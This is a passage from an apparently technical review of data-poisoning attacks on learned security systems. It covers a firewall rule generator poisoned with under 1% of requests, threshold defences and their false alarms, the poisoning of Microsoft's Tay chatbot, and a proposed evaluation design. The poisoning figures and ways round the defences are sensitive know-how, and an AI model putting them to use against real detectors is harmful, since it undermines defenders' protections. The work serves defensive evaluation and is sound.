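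In all these attacks, the attacker knew the clean training set, the model and the training method. Xu and colleagues note that such attacks do much worse when the attacker must rely on a substitute model, so even the rates for hard targets may be higher than a typical outsider would achieve.

### A firewall that learns from live traffic

*WAPP* (2026) describes a system that writes rules for a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a website. For each field in a form, the system learns what legitimate visitors enter, and the firewall blocks anything else. The system learns from live traffic and has no clean data to start from.

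The developers describe their simulated attacker in unusual detail, covering its goal, number of sources, timing, skill at writing malicious inputs, knowledge, and ability to adapt. They classify its knowledge as absent, partial or complete on each dimension of the FAIL model. They also require poisoned requests to have passed the firewall's existing rules, because the system does not learn from blocked requests.

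Without further protection, the system was easy to poison. On the username field of one test application, rules learned from 990 clean requests blocked all ten test attacks. When poison made up 0.2% of the training data, or about two requests, the rules let through 17% of the attacks on average. At 0.5% they let through half, and at 1% all of them. The attacker needed to know almost nothing about normal usernames, apparently because a few unusual values were enough to widen the rules.

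The developers then added several checks. The system learns a rule only if the requests come from at least 50 addresses and span at least 12 hours, and it allows a special character only if at least 90% of observed values contain it. In a test with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned training records, the full set of checks cut the share of attacks that got through from 35% to 9%.

The developers also tested an attacker who adapted to the first two checks by using 60 addresses for more than 12 hours. This attacker failed in all 20 tests because the character they wanted to add never appeared in more than half of the values. If legitimate visitors never use a character, an attacker has to send nine poisoned values for every legitimate one to make it appear in 90% of the values. If 80% of legitimate values already contain it, one poisoned value for each legitimate one is enough. An attacker who knew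 the normal data could therefore look for the fields that are easiest to poison. The developers say their result does not imply resistance to every adaptive attack.

The same 90% rule caused serious false alarms. Even without poisoning, the protected firewall blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames in the first application and every legitimate comment in another. The developers' limit for false alarms was 5%. If they had reported only how many attacks got through, the defence would have looked like a complete success on these fields, although it blocked legitimate input, which is what an availability attacker wants. All the tests used controlled applications, so the rates on a busy public site may differ.

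### What a result can support

A failed attack is good evidence for a defence only if someone designed the attack to beat that defence. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with a detector of malicious PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov published in 2013. Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files, and they suggested that the classifier was robust because it separated files in a complicated, nonlinear way. But the strategy was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues developed one that followed the nonlinear classifier's gradient, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

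Poisoning experiments can go wrong in the same way. Giving the attacker full knowledge makes no difference if the attack does not use that knowledge, and the attack Paudice and colleagues used in their test did not take their outlier filter into account.

A successful full-knowledge attack shows that the damage is possible under the stated assumptions, but not how likely it is that someone will have the training data, be able to add enough poison, and want to. Biggio and Roli caution that real attackers may not have the goals that researchers assign to them. In one of their examples of poisoning outside the laboratory, users needed no special knowledge to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make offensive remarks, which led Microsoft to shut it down after 16 hours.

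A failed attack by someone with limited knowledge is the hardest result to interpret, because the defence may have worked, but the attack may also have been weak or the substitute data poor. A successful attack is more informative, because an attacker with better data should do at least as well. Success is strong evidence of a practical risk if the attacker's data came from an independent source and the amount of poisoned data was realistic.

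### An example evaluation

Suppose a university wants to know how badly poisoning could harm an anomaly detector for requests to its web server, and how much the harm depends on the attacker's knowledge of normal traffic. It could divide the data as follows:

| Data | Source | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's training sample | University's server | March |
| Trusted data, if the defence uses any | University's server | February |
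| Test data | University's server | April |
| Attacker's data: same source | University's server, different visitors | March |
| Attacker's data: old | University's server | Previous September |
| Attacker's data: other source | Another university's server | March |
| Attacker's data: other source and old | Another university's server | Previous September |

Using different visitors prevents requests from one session from appearing on both sides. The attacker gets 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 requests from one of the four sources, trains a copy of the detector on part of them, and uses the rest to predict the damage. The people who design the attack should not see the April data and should record the damage they expect before measuring the real damage.

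In a separate full-knowledge run, the attacker has the March training sample, the trusted data, the code, the thresholds and the trained detector. The researchers redesign the attack for each defence they test. Even this attacker does not get April's requests, because they did not exist in March.

The researchers repeat each attack with poison equal to 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% of the clean training data. Four sources and four sample sizes give 16 kinds of limited-knowledge attacker, and the full-knowledge attacker makes 17. Five amounts of poison and ten repetitions bring the total to 850 runs, plus a few without poison for comparison. Ten repetitions are enough to draw a curve but not to rule out an occasional success, because an attack that fails in ten independent runs could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

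For each kind of attacker, the researchers plot the damage against the amount of poison. One set of curves shows the share of malicious requests that the detector accepts, and another shows the share of legitimate requests that it rejects. Biggio and Roli recommend such curves because a detector that does better than another without an attack may do worse as the attack gets stronger. The researchers should also report results for individual targets, since an average may not reveal that attacks on some targets always succeed.

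The full-knowledge curve serves as an upper limit for the others, but only for this method of attack. A cleverer attacker might do more damage, and only a certificate could rule that out. The researchers can also learn something by comparing the full-knowledge run with the runs that used another university's data:

| Full knowledge | Other university's data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Hiding the training sample gives little protection |
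| Succeeds | Fails | Knowledge matters, but better substitute data might be enough |
| Fails | Fails | The defence works against this attack, or the attack is weak |
| Fails | Succeeds | The full-knowledge attack makes poor use of what the attacker knows |

The curves for different sample sizes help with the second case. If the attack keeps improving as the attacker collects more requests from the other university, a larger sample might close the gap. If it stops improving, the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the two universities' traffic, which the researchers can measure directly, for example with the Jensen-Shannon distance that Severi and colleagues used.

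To see what the knowledge is worth, the university can compare how much poison each attacker needs to do the same damage. Suppose it considers the detector useless once 10% of malicious requests get through, and the curves (with invented numbers) reach that level as follows:

| Attacker's knowledge | Poison needed | Requests, if March had 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| Same server, same month | 1.1% | 1,100 |
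| Same server, six months old | 2% | 2,000 |
| Another university, same month | 4% | 4,000 |

In this example, keeping the March sample secret forces the attacker to send only 100 more requests. An attacker who has to use another university's data needs four times as many requests, but 4,000 a month is only about 130 a day, which one computer can easily send. The university would do better to limit how much any visitor can contribute to the training data. On a site with 100 million requests a month, at the same percentages, the best-informed attacker would need one million requests and the worst-informed four million, and the difference might expose the attack or make it too expensive.
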